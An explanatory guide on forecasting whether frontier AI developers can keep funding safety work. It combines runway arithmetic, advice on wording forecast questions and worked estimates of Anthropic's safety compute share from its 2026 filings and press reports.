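# How to forecast whether frontier AI developers can keep paying for safety work

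## What has to be forecast, and how to word the question

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Their safety spending covers the staff, compute and outside contracts used to make models safe, test them for danger and secure them. Compute means the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models, and safety researchers need it as much as the rest of the company does.

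Each developer largely decides for itself how much safety work to fund, so the work can stop because money runs out, because money gets tight, or because managers prefer to spend it on something else. The sums in 2026 are large enough to make all three possibilities worth asking about. OpenAI is on track to use up $45 billion of cash this year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from the public in November, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

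### Two forecasts and a formula

Estimating the chance of a safety cut takes two forecasts. The first is whether the developer will meet its bills up to some date, and the second is whether it will keep paying for safety work in a given financial condition. These are best kept separate, because neither a huge loss nor a huge bank balance is a reliable guide to whether safety work will continue.

In words, the probability of a safety cut is the sum, over the financial conditions a developer might be in, of the probability of the condition times the probability of a cut in that condition. With three conditions, which the symbols shorten to "enough", "dependent" and "out", that gives:

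P(cut) = P(enough) × P(cut | enough) + P(dependent) × P(cut | dependent) + P(out) × P(cut | out)

The vertical bar reads "given". Statisticians know this as the law of total probability, and it works only if the conditions never overlap and between them cover every possibility. These do:

- Enough cash without new capital. The cash in hand, plus what the business brings in, covers everything the developer plans to spend up to the chosen date.
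- Dependent on new capital and getting it. The plans cost more than that, and investors or lenders supply enough for the developer to make every payment as it falls due.
- Out of cash. The developer cannot meet the payments due from cash in hand plus whatever new capital it can raise.

Suppose a developer asks investors for $30 billion, gets half, and trims its plans so that it can still pay its bills. It counts as "dependent", since it needed the money and stayed solvent, but it is in a much worse position than a developer that can easily raise all it asks for. The probability of a cut given "dependent" has to average over both cases. A forecaster who finds that too coarse can split "dependent" into two conditions, which adds a fourth term to the sum.

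If a developer will almost certainly have enough cash, the formula puts the chance of a cut at roughly P(cut | enough), so further work on the developer's revenue model will hardly change the estimate. If a developer needs each new funding round to keep operating, the financial forecast matters a great deal.

### Cash, burn and runway

Sorting a developer into one of these conditions starts with three quantities. Suppose a company has $24 billion in the bank. In a year it collects $8 billion from customers and spends $20 billion, including on equipment and buildings. Its free cash flow (cash from operations minus investment in equipment and buildings) is minus $12 billion. Negative free cash flow is called cash burn. Runway is cash divided by annual burn, which here is 24 / 12, or two years. If the burn grows to $18 billion in the second year, the $12 billion left after the first year lasts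 eight more months, so the runway is 20 months.

So the condition depends on the date. The invented company has enough cash for the next twelve months but needs new capital to get through the next three years.

OpenAI's finances show the same thing. According to dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026), a German agency report that draws on The Information, OpenAI held more than $100 billion of liquid funds at the end of September and expects to burn $40 billion in 2027. At that rate its funds would last about two and a half years, enough to get through 2027 without new investors. But Dina relays a Financial Times account of a July presentation in which OpenAI projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion, roughly double the cash it had, so the answer to a question about 2030 depends on whether OpenAI can raise new capital.

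A runway estimate is only as accurate as its forecast of burn, and OpenAI's burn for 2026 is running about 80% above the company's own earlier forecast. A company that is raising money also may not need it by the date in question. OpenAI has been seeking $20 billion, cut from $30 billion, and had raised only about $15 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). The article still judged that a modest shortfall would not threaten the company's survival, given its reserves.

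Anthropic looks financially safer today, but its long-term spending commitments could become a problem. The newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, examines the company's prospectus (the S-1, which a company files before selling shares to the American public). It reports $131 billion on hand, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity in future years, often payable whether or not the buyer uses it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) notes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup that spending. If revenue falls short, Anthropic could depend on investors a few years from now, even though it has enough cash in 2026.

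### Why the bank balance does not settle the matter

A company with plenty of money can still cut staff. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue up 26% on the year before and headcount down 15%. The headcount figure covers the whole workforce, so it doesn't show what happened to safety staff. For an AI developer, the more likely motive for cutting safety work is competition for compute. Chips that run safety experiments could instead train the next model or serve customers. Being rich doesn't ease this pressure and may well increase it, because a fast-growing product needs more chips.

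Anthropic is an interesting test because it presents itself as the safety-minded developer. When Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion funding round in May, it listed safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) first among the things the money "is expected to advance", but that wording doesn't commit it to any amount. thezvi reads the later prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as basing the business plan on using AI to build better AI, without which it would lose to rivals. This is one commentator's reading, and any company has reason to sound ordinary in a prospectus. But David Hsu of the Wharton business school similarly told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could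 outpace safety. More capital can therefore also speed up the growth in capability that safety work has to keep pace with.

The opposite case is a company short of money that leaves safety alone. If safety work takes $0.3 billion of the invented developer's $20 billion, abolishing it lowers the burn from $12 billion to $11.7 billion and extends the runway by less than three weeks. Cutting everything else by 5% extends it by about two months. With a safety budget that small, a desperate finance chief gains almost nothing by cutting it and may lose staff, business customers or the goodwill of regulators. Laws and contracts can also make the budget hard to cut.

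A weak point in this argument is that companies in trouble often cut whatever brings in no revenue this year, even if they could save more elsewhere. If they order every team to lose a tenth of its people, that includes the safety team. P(cut | dependent) is therefore probably higher than P(cut | enough), and P(cut | out) is probably the highest, though even then a buyer might keep the safety staff. We need evidence to estimate how large these differences are.

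### Standalone developers and developers with a parent

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone developers with no profitable parent business to cover their losses. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so a different half of the formula matters more for them.

A profitable parent company can still spend more cash than it brings in. Alphabet's capital spending reached a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). It made a profit of $26.2 billion that quarter but also sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Analysts expect its free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September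 2027 (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*). Meta's free cash flow was also slightly negative, at minus $2.1 billion, but the company held $82 billion of cash and securities.

Applied mechanically, the categories would put Alphabet under "dependent" on these figures, but it could leave that category more easily than OpenAI could. Alphabet's operations brought in about $42 billion that quarter, so it could have stopped burning cash by cutting capital spending by 18%. OpenAI's running costs, including stock-based pay, exceeded its $10 billion revenue by about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. To close a gap like that, it would have to cut back the business itself.

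Google DeepMind and Meta have almost no chance of running out of cash in the next couple of years, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the parent company's willingness to pay. That willingness can weaken. Alphabet's shares fell about 11% in after-hours trading on the day of those results, and shareholders who dislike the spending on AI may press for savings. You can't tell from a cash-flow statement whether those savings would come from safety teams.

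xAI falls between the two groups. It merged in February 2026 with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in a deal worth $1.25 trillion according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). So it has a parent, and the parent made $4.4 billion in the third quarter. But SpaceX had lost $541 million the quarter before, and AI took $16.4 billion of its $19.6 billion of capital spending, as Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports. Cash in hand stood at $51.3 billion at the end of September in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the American securities regulator. With capital spending heading for $35 to 40 billion in the fourth quarter alone, the broker's note Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026) estimates that the company needs to raise more cash within six months, and that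 on an optimistic view it could fund itself by 2028.

Another reason to treat xAI separately is that a slump in demand for AI would hurt both xAI and SpaceX, the parent that supports it. AI now makes up more than half of SpaceX's sales, and most of that comes from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Only the Starlink satellite business and rocket launches would soften the loss, whereas Google's search advertising would probably hold up better. For xAI, a forecaster therefore needs a full forecast of both SpaceX's finances, modelled much like OpenAI's, and its management's willingness to pay for safety work.

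### Wording a question that can be settled

Neither forecast is very useful unless someone can later check it. The public forecasting site Metaculus says in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* that a question should pass the clairvoyance test of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if someone who could see the future could give it a definite answer. Wording that seems clear often fails this test. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made of cultured meat. By late 2021, nobody could settle the bet without first deciding what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two sides had to bring in an arbiter.

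A question about safety spending needs five things.

- A developer, with a rule for mergers. "xAI" is already a division of SpaceX, and Musk has confirmed that committees at SpaceX and Tesla are discussing a combination, as Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports.
- A date, the same one for the financial condition and for the cut. Otherwise the terms of the formula do not belong together.
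- A measure. Dollars show the size of the effort but flatter a fast-growing company. The share of research compute comes closest to showing priorities, though outsiders can seldom see it. Staff are the easiest to count, and a reorganisation or a change of job titles can distort the count. All three depend on where one draws the line around safety work, which is hard to do from outside.
- A threshold against a stated baseline, large enough that ordinary turnover will not cross it.
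- Someone to decide, with a named source and a fall-back in case that source disappears.

A question writer can specify every detail in advance, or state the intention and a procedure for deciding doubtful cases later. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes these as front-loading and back-loading the work. Questions about safety budgets probably need a good deal of back-loading, because nobody can foresee how a developer will rearrange its teams. However, such questions suit a private panel better than a public site. Metaculus, for example, normally rejects a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle.

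Now take "Will OpenAI stay committed to safety?" A clairvoyant who had watched the whole of 2027 would still have to ask what "committed" meant. The remedy in the Metaculus rules is to replace such a question with several specific ones. Three candidates:

1. On 31 December 2027, will OpenAI employ at least 25% fewer people whose main job is safety than on 31 December 2026? A panel of three, named in advance, counts them from OpenAI's own figures or, failing those, from public professional profiles, using a list of job types fixed at the start.
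2. Will the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to safety work be at least a quarter lower in 2027 than in 2026 (a fall from 8% to 6%, say)? Figures that OpenAI or an outside auditor publishes by 30 June 2028 settle it. If neither publishes any, the question is void.
3. Will OpenAI spend at least 10% fewer dollars on safety work in 2027 than in 2026? The same panel makes both estimates by one written method and publishes them by 30 June 2028.

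The staff question doesn't measure compute or whether anyone listens to the people counted. The count would also fall if OpenAI's models took over testing that employees used to do, even though safety work might not suffer.

The compute question is closest in spirit to the original, but it may never get an answer. A developer whose share had fallen would also have more reason to withhold the figure, so the forecasts that do get scored would make developers look steadier than they are.

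Asking whether safety spending will fall in dollars ignores revenue growth. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If its safety spending rose by half over the same period, the answer would clearly be "no", even though that spending would have halved relative to revenue.

Rethink Priorities argues that a proxy of this kind is acceptable as long as it carries substantial information about the thing one cares about. By that standard, the staff and dollar questions are worth asking together, along with the compute question in case compute figures are published. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires a question's title to match its detailed terms, so "Will OpenAI abandon safety?" is the wrong title for a question about a 10% fall in safety spending. "Cut" in the formula also has to mean the same fall that the question specifies.

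Asking the same questions about every developer and every year also helps, because it gives more outcomes to judge the forecasts by. A single outcome can hardly distinguish a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%.

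## Estimating how much a developer spends on safety now

A forecast that safety spending will fall by some percentage needs a starting figure. Company accounts have no standard line for safety, so an outsider has to estimate how much of a reported cost went to safety work. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, this method gives about $0.5 billion, roughly 3% of its operating costs. The true figure could easily be half that, or twice as much under a broader definition of safety work.

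### What to count

Depending on the definition, safety work could be none of what a developer does or all of it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define capabilities work, meaning work that makes models more capable, so that laws or voluntary pledges could limit the compute it uses. They note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, leaving nothing to count as safety work, and propose a narrower one. Anthropic contends in its draft prospectus that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* Taken literally, that would count the cost of every training run as safety spending.

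A workable test is whether the developer would still pay for the work if its models were harmless. It would still need lawyers and a secure payroll system, but not people to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. The test sorts the usual candidates roughly as follows.

| Activity | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (getting models to act as their developers intend) and interpretability | yes | yes | yes |
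| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitoring for misuse and blocking dangerous requests | no | yes | yes |
| Protecting models from theft and keeping AI agents contained | no | yes | yes |
| Outside evaluators and research grants | no | yes | yes |
| Policy staff and research on AI's economic effects | no | no | yes |

The middle column is safety spending as defined at the outset. Security fits that definition least well. A developer would protect its models from competitors even if the models were harmless, so part of the cost is an ordinary business expense. It still belongs there because a thief who copied a model could remove its safeguards.

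The estimate excludes policy staff because much of their work is lobbying, which a company would pay for even if its products were harmless. Whether to count economic research is less clear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying economic change and its effects on society. If Anthropic spent it all in one half-year, it would add about 40% to the $0.5 billion, but the company will more likely spread it over a longer period.

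What counts as safety matters as much for compute as for staff. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a compute disclosure for an imaginary developer, which puts 64% of compute into capabilities research, 4% into other research such as safety, 4% into safeguard classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous material) and 19% into serving customers. Counting only the other research as safety gives a share of 4%, and adding the classifiers doubles it to 8%. Dividing the other research by all research compute gives 4/68, or about 6%. A quoted "safety share" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as safety and what total it was divided by.

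### Work that also improves the product

Safety work that also improves the product is harder to classify than anything in the table. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, and customers pay more for a model that does as they ask. A developer could honestly count the cost as safety spending, capabilities spending, or half of each.

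When Anthropic published a safety share for its research compute in September, it called the figure conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when the compute advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That rule doesn't show how Anthropic counted work that helped safety somewhat more than capability. If Anthropic counted all of it as safety, part of the safety share also went toward improving its product.

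Westover and Sheffield lean the same way as Anthropic, but for a different reason. They expect companies that face a limit on capabilities work to relabel their projects, so they would rather misclassify some harmless work as capabilities than let real capabilities work escape the limit. This makes sense for enforcing a limit, but it will tend to underestimate safety spending. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, though these include a good deal of safety research.

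Suppose that work serving safety and capabilities equally takes up 6% of a developer's research compute, and purely safety-related work takes up another 6%. The developer's reported safety share is 6% if it counts the shared work as capabilities, 9% if it splits that work evenly, and 12% if it counts it as safety. It could therefore double its reported share by changing the counting rule, without changing how it uses its compute. A forecast question about the share has to specify the rule as well as the number.

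### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

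The public version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 26 October. It describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and gives no rule for dividing it between training, research and serving customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* points out. The filing is still preliminary, and thezvi expects the next amendment to include third-quarter results. Anyone updating the estimate should check that amendment for new costs and any safety figure.

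The most useful number comes from outside the prospectus, in Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, 6% of the company's AI research compute went to safety work, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes as work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. That is close to the narrow column of the table. For research led by AI agents, the safety share was 12%.

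These two figures are easy to misread. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Anthropic's figures are shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, and they cover much more than monitoring. The 12% applies only to the part of the research that AI led, so it isn't the top of a range. Taking 12% of Anthropic's whole compute bill for the half-year gives $1.07 billion, three times the $0.36 billion from taking 6% of research compute.

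The gap between 6% and 12% may also matter for forecasts. If AI-led work used a quarter of the research compute (an invented proportion), the other three quarters must have had a safety share of about 4% for the average to be 6%. If AI-led work grew to half of the total and the safety share of each part stayed the same, the average would rise to 8%. Anthropic's safety share could therefore rise because AI does more of the research, even if no manager decided to give safety a higher priority.

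A single week is also a small sample. If a large training run doubled everyone else's chip use a month later while the safety teams' use stayed the same, the safety teams' share would fall from 6% to about 3%. Postponing a run raises their share, and Anthropic did delay training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The figures are Anthropic's own, although it plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor such metrics.

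### A worked estimate for the first half of 2026

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost a total of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion for free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's internal use of its own models.

Multiplying this by a safety share gives the cost of safety compute. The estimate also needs to include staff. If Anthropic had 300 people working mainly on safety, and each cost $1 million a year in salary, shares and benefits, staff would cost $0.15 billion for half a year. The headcount and the cost per person are both guesses, which a forecaster with better numbers can replace.

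| Safety share of research compute | Compute ($ billion) | Staff ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 6% (Anthropic's July figure) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The estimate depends most on the share of compute that goes to safety. Raising that share from 2% to 10% adds $0.47 billion, while raising the number of safety staff from 150 to 600 adds only about $0.23 billion. The uncertainty about free access matters little, because including the whole $0.64 billion would add less than $0.04 billion of safety compute at a 6% share.

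If the July figure is accurate to within two percentage points, the range for compute narrows to between $0.24 billion and $0.47 billion, and headcount becomes about as important. The choice of what to count as safety work then matters most. The table covers narrow safety research and leaves out most of what the middle definition adds. For example, safeguard classifiers probably run alongside the models that serve customers, so their cost would be part of the $2.38 billion. Each tenth of that sum spent on classifiers would add $0.24 billion to safety spending. If work that serves safety and capability equally took up another 6% of research compute, counting it in full would add $0.36 billion. Adding the $0.24 billion and the $0.36 billion would bring the total to about $1.1 billion.

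For developers that publish no safety share, 6% is a reasonable starting point. It is more likely to be too high than too low, since Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer. The range around it should be wider than the one for Anthropic.

The accounting cost also understates what safety compute costs Anthropic while chips are scarce. The company told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had. It earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving them, so at that rate the $0.36 billion of safety compute could have brought in around $2.4 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because new customers might pay less and not every research chip suits customer service. Even so, the forgone revenue weakens the argument that managers gain almost nothing by cutting a small safety budget. The gain from a cut is largest when demand is strong. In a slump,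 Anthropic would have idle chips, many of which it would still have to pay for under its compute commitments, so taking compute from safety researchers would save very little.

### Dollars, shares or people

Dollars, compute shares and headcounts can move in different directions, so a forecaster has to choose which of them the question is about. The amount spent on safety compute is the share times the base:

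safety compute in dollars = safety share × research compute in dollars

Anthropic has grown so fast that its safety spending could rise even if the share going to safety fell sharply. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's training, research and internal use at no less than $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025, so the minimum grew almost fivefold in a year. Suppose the safety share had been 10% in 2025 and 5% in 2026. Spending on safety compute would have risen from $0.12 billion to $0.30 billion even though the share had halved. Anthropic would have needed a share of only 2% in 2026 to hold the dollars steady. While growth continues at anything like this rate, asking whether the dollars will fall is therefore close to asking whether the whole company will shrink.

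The share can also exaggerate an improvement. Larsen and Dean's second invented disclosure shows the same imaginary developer after it has moved compute away from capabilities research, which falls from 64% to 19% of the total. Other research rises from 4% to 11% of the total, which is not quite triple, but its share of research compute rises about sixfold, from 6% to 37%. Anthropic says it would expect its own numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together. Forecasters answering a question about the share through 2027 should therefore also look at the dollar estimate.

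Neither measure is good at detecting cheap but important work. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap they had been set, for about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This was one problem in a demonstration that Anthropic ran itself, so it is weak evidence about safety research in general. But $18,000 is about 0.0003% of the $5.93 billion, so a developer could start or cancel dozens of such projects without visibly changing its compute share.

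Outside evaluation is another example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, takes no payment from developers, but they give it access to their models and tokens (the units of text by which developers bill for use), according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This work may never appear in the accounts as a contract. When evaluators do need cash, the sums are small compared with a developer's budget. One evaluation company said it would need information about unpublished software flaws for a harder cybersecurity test, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* puts the price at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. Information about a hundred flaws would cost $5 to 10 million, or no more than 3% of Anthropic's estimated safety compute for half a year. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study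 a model before its release. A developer could cut that time further without affecting any of the three measures, so outside access needs a separate question.

A staff count also falls when AI takes over people's work, so it needs to be paired with a compute estimate, even a rough one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the share that goes to compute and equipment rather than people. In the central estimate for Anthropic, compute accounts for about 70% of safety spending. If safety staff fell by a quarter while safety compute doubled, Anthropic would probably have replaced people with AI agents. If both fell, that would suggest a real cut.

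For Anthropic, the share of research compute is now the best of the three forecast targets, because the company says it will publish the figure regularly. The question should specify Anthropic's July 2026 rule for ties and use an average over several weeks if Anthropic provides one. It should also require the panel to void the question if the rule changes and Anthropic doesn't restate the earlier figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that all frontier developers should report such splits regularly and have outside auditors check them. Until other developers do, a staff count based on a fixed list of job types is the more practical target for them, despite its weaknesses.

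## Reading the developers' accounts

How close a developer is to running out of money depends on its revenue, losses and cash. Anthropic has published these figures since October 2026. OpenAI has not, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX publish accounts for the whole company, which show little about the part that trains AI models.

### Which figures to trust

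The available figures come from six kinds of source. From most to least reliable:

1. Audited annual accounts in a public filing. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion and net loss of $41.9 billion, which Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) takes from the prospectus, belong here. The audit is complete, but capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points out that auditors don't have to name the items they found hardest to check until a company's first annual report after listing.
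2. Unaudited quarterly accounts in a public filing. All of Anthropic's 2026 results are of this kind, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The regulator doesn't vouch for them either: Anthropic had to print on the prospectus cover that no regulator had passed on its accuracy.
3. Leaked audited accounts. OpenAI's 2025 statement reached the public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified it, according to capefearadvisors.
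4. Investor documents that reporters have seen. The Wall Street Journal took OpenAI's third-quarter results from such documents, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The company decides which costs to leave out of them.
5. Run rates that a company publishes. A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a year, and each company chooses its own method.
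6. Figures from unnamed people. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on one "person familiar with the matter".

The order of the second and third is debatable. Unaudited accounts rank higher here because anyone can read the whole filing and investors can sue the company and its banks over false statements in it.

How much to trust a leaked figure depends on what it measures as well as where it came from. Before Anthropic filed its third-quarter results, press reports put its revenue at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin (operating profit before stock-based pay and some other costs, as a share of revenue) at 11%, according to thezvi. Anthropic then filed figures of $16.96 billion and 15%. The leaked revenue was off by less than 1%, but the difference in margin was worth about $0.7 billion of profit. The two margins may have excluded different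 costs. Revenue for a finished quarter leaves little room for such differences, so a leak of it deserves more trust than a leaked margin or run rate.

Other companies' filings provide a partial check. capefearadvisors counted 999 filings to the US securities regulator that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. SpaceX, for example, disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. But Google's larger cloud deal with Anthropic appears only within a total of hundreds of billions of dollars, and a deal with CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings.

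### Anthropic's two losses

Anthropic had an operating loss of $0.7 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The operating loss is revenue of $16.3 billion minus about $17 billion in operating costs, including $8.95 billion for compute. The net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of what the company owns or owes.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that net loss to revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can swap for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company is worth $100 billion, those shares are worth $1 billion. If its value rises to $300 billion, they are worth $3 billion. Accounting rules treat the note as something the company owes, so the company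 records a $2 billion loss even though it hasn't paid anyone anything.

So the loss grows as investors become more optimistic. Anthropic recorded such charges of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. thezvi adds that the notes are in effect already converted into shares, so Anthropic will not have to repay them in cash.

The operating loss and the revaluation account for all but about $7.6 billion of the first-half loss. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) breaks down the $104.0 billion net loss for the first nine months. It lists a $1.3 billion operating loss, $94.3 billion of revaluations and $10.4 billion of other expenses, mostly from recording the assets and liabilities created by financing deals with partners. These add up to $106.0 billion, so Anthropic must also have had about $2 billion of non-operating income,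 probably interest on its cash.

The two losses are barely related in the quarterly figures. The first-quarter column below is the first half minus the second quarter.

| Anthropic, 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Net loss | 14.4 | 66.3 | 23.3 |

The second quarter had both the best operating result and by far the worst net loss. A forecaster judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills should therefore start with the operating result, then check which operating costs involve cash.

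Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to two things: $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Adding back the donation charges turns the loss of $567 million into a profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports a margin of 15%, or about $2.5 billion, on Anthropic's own adjusted measure, which also leaves out stock-based pay. Anthropic has to pay for the short-term compute in cash, so that expense belongs in any estimate of what the company can afford until it is replaced with cheaper long-term capacity, as Anthropic expects.

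Stock-based pay also costs some cash eventually. Anthropic expects to owe about $3.8 billion in tax when employees receive their promised shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

Cash flow can therefore look better or worse than the operating result. In the first half, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion despite its operating loss. Stock-based pay and the other adjustments explain roughly $2.2 billion of the $4.6 billion gap between the two. The rest may come from customers who paid Anthropic in advance or suppliers it had not yet paid, in which case some of that benefit could reverse in a later period.

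The third-quarter accounts also raise the estimate of safety spending. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure over nine months, including about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year. If research and training still took two-thirds of the third-quarter spending, and safety took 6% of that, safety compute cost about $0.39 billion in the quarter, compared with $0.36 billion in the previous two quarters combined. Part of the increase comes from a higher price per chip, because short-term compute costs more. Estimated safety spending could therefore rise even if Anthropic's safety teams used the same number of chips.

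The filing also gives Anthropic's headcount, which was about 5,300 at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The guess of 300 safety staff would be nearly 6% of that workforce.

### How much cash Anthropic has

Reports of Anthropic's cash at the end of June give both $112 billion and $131 billion. The lower figure is cash and cash equivalents, meaning bank deposits and investments a company can turn into cash almost immediately. The higher figure adds short-term investments, which take a little longer to sell. A third figure, for the end of September, also includes a bank credit line.

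| Anthropic ($ billion) | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | 112.4 | 95.6 |
| Short-term investments | 19.3 | 36.3 |
| Total | 131.7 | 131.9 |
| Total with the available credit line | – | 146.6 |

The first row fell by almost $17 billion in three months because Anthropic moved about that much into short-term investments. The total, which hardly changed, is the right figure for runway, since the first row alone makes the transfer look like spending. The credit line is money Anthropic would have to borrow, so it counts as new capital.

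Five years after its founding, Anthropic still held all but about $9 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. According to Understanding AI (2026), only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June.

Anthropic's November share sale raised about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly doubling September's total of $131.9 billion. About $91.6 billion came from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD (Anthropic, 2026). The headline total of $119.5 billion also includes shares sold by existing holders, who kept the proceeds. Adding Anthropic's proceeds to September's total and subtracting the $3.8 billion of tax gives roughly $246 billion. This is an estimate until Anthropic publishes its year-end accounts, and it excludes fees and whatever Anthropic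 earned or spent in the fourth quarter.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to the audited statement that capefearadvisors relays. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion, and its net loss was $60.4 billion. The $39.5 billion difference has much the same cause as Anthropic's: the rising value of securities that investors can convert into shares.

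OpenAI's 2025 statement shows that about half of its total costs went to Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder. If OpenAI ran short of cash and paid late, Microsoft would have a reason to renegotiate the bill, since forcing a default would damage its own investment. On the other hand, about 9% of revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that has put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. If those two lost confidence in OpenAI, it could lose customers and funders at the same time.

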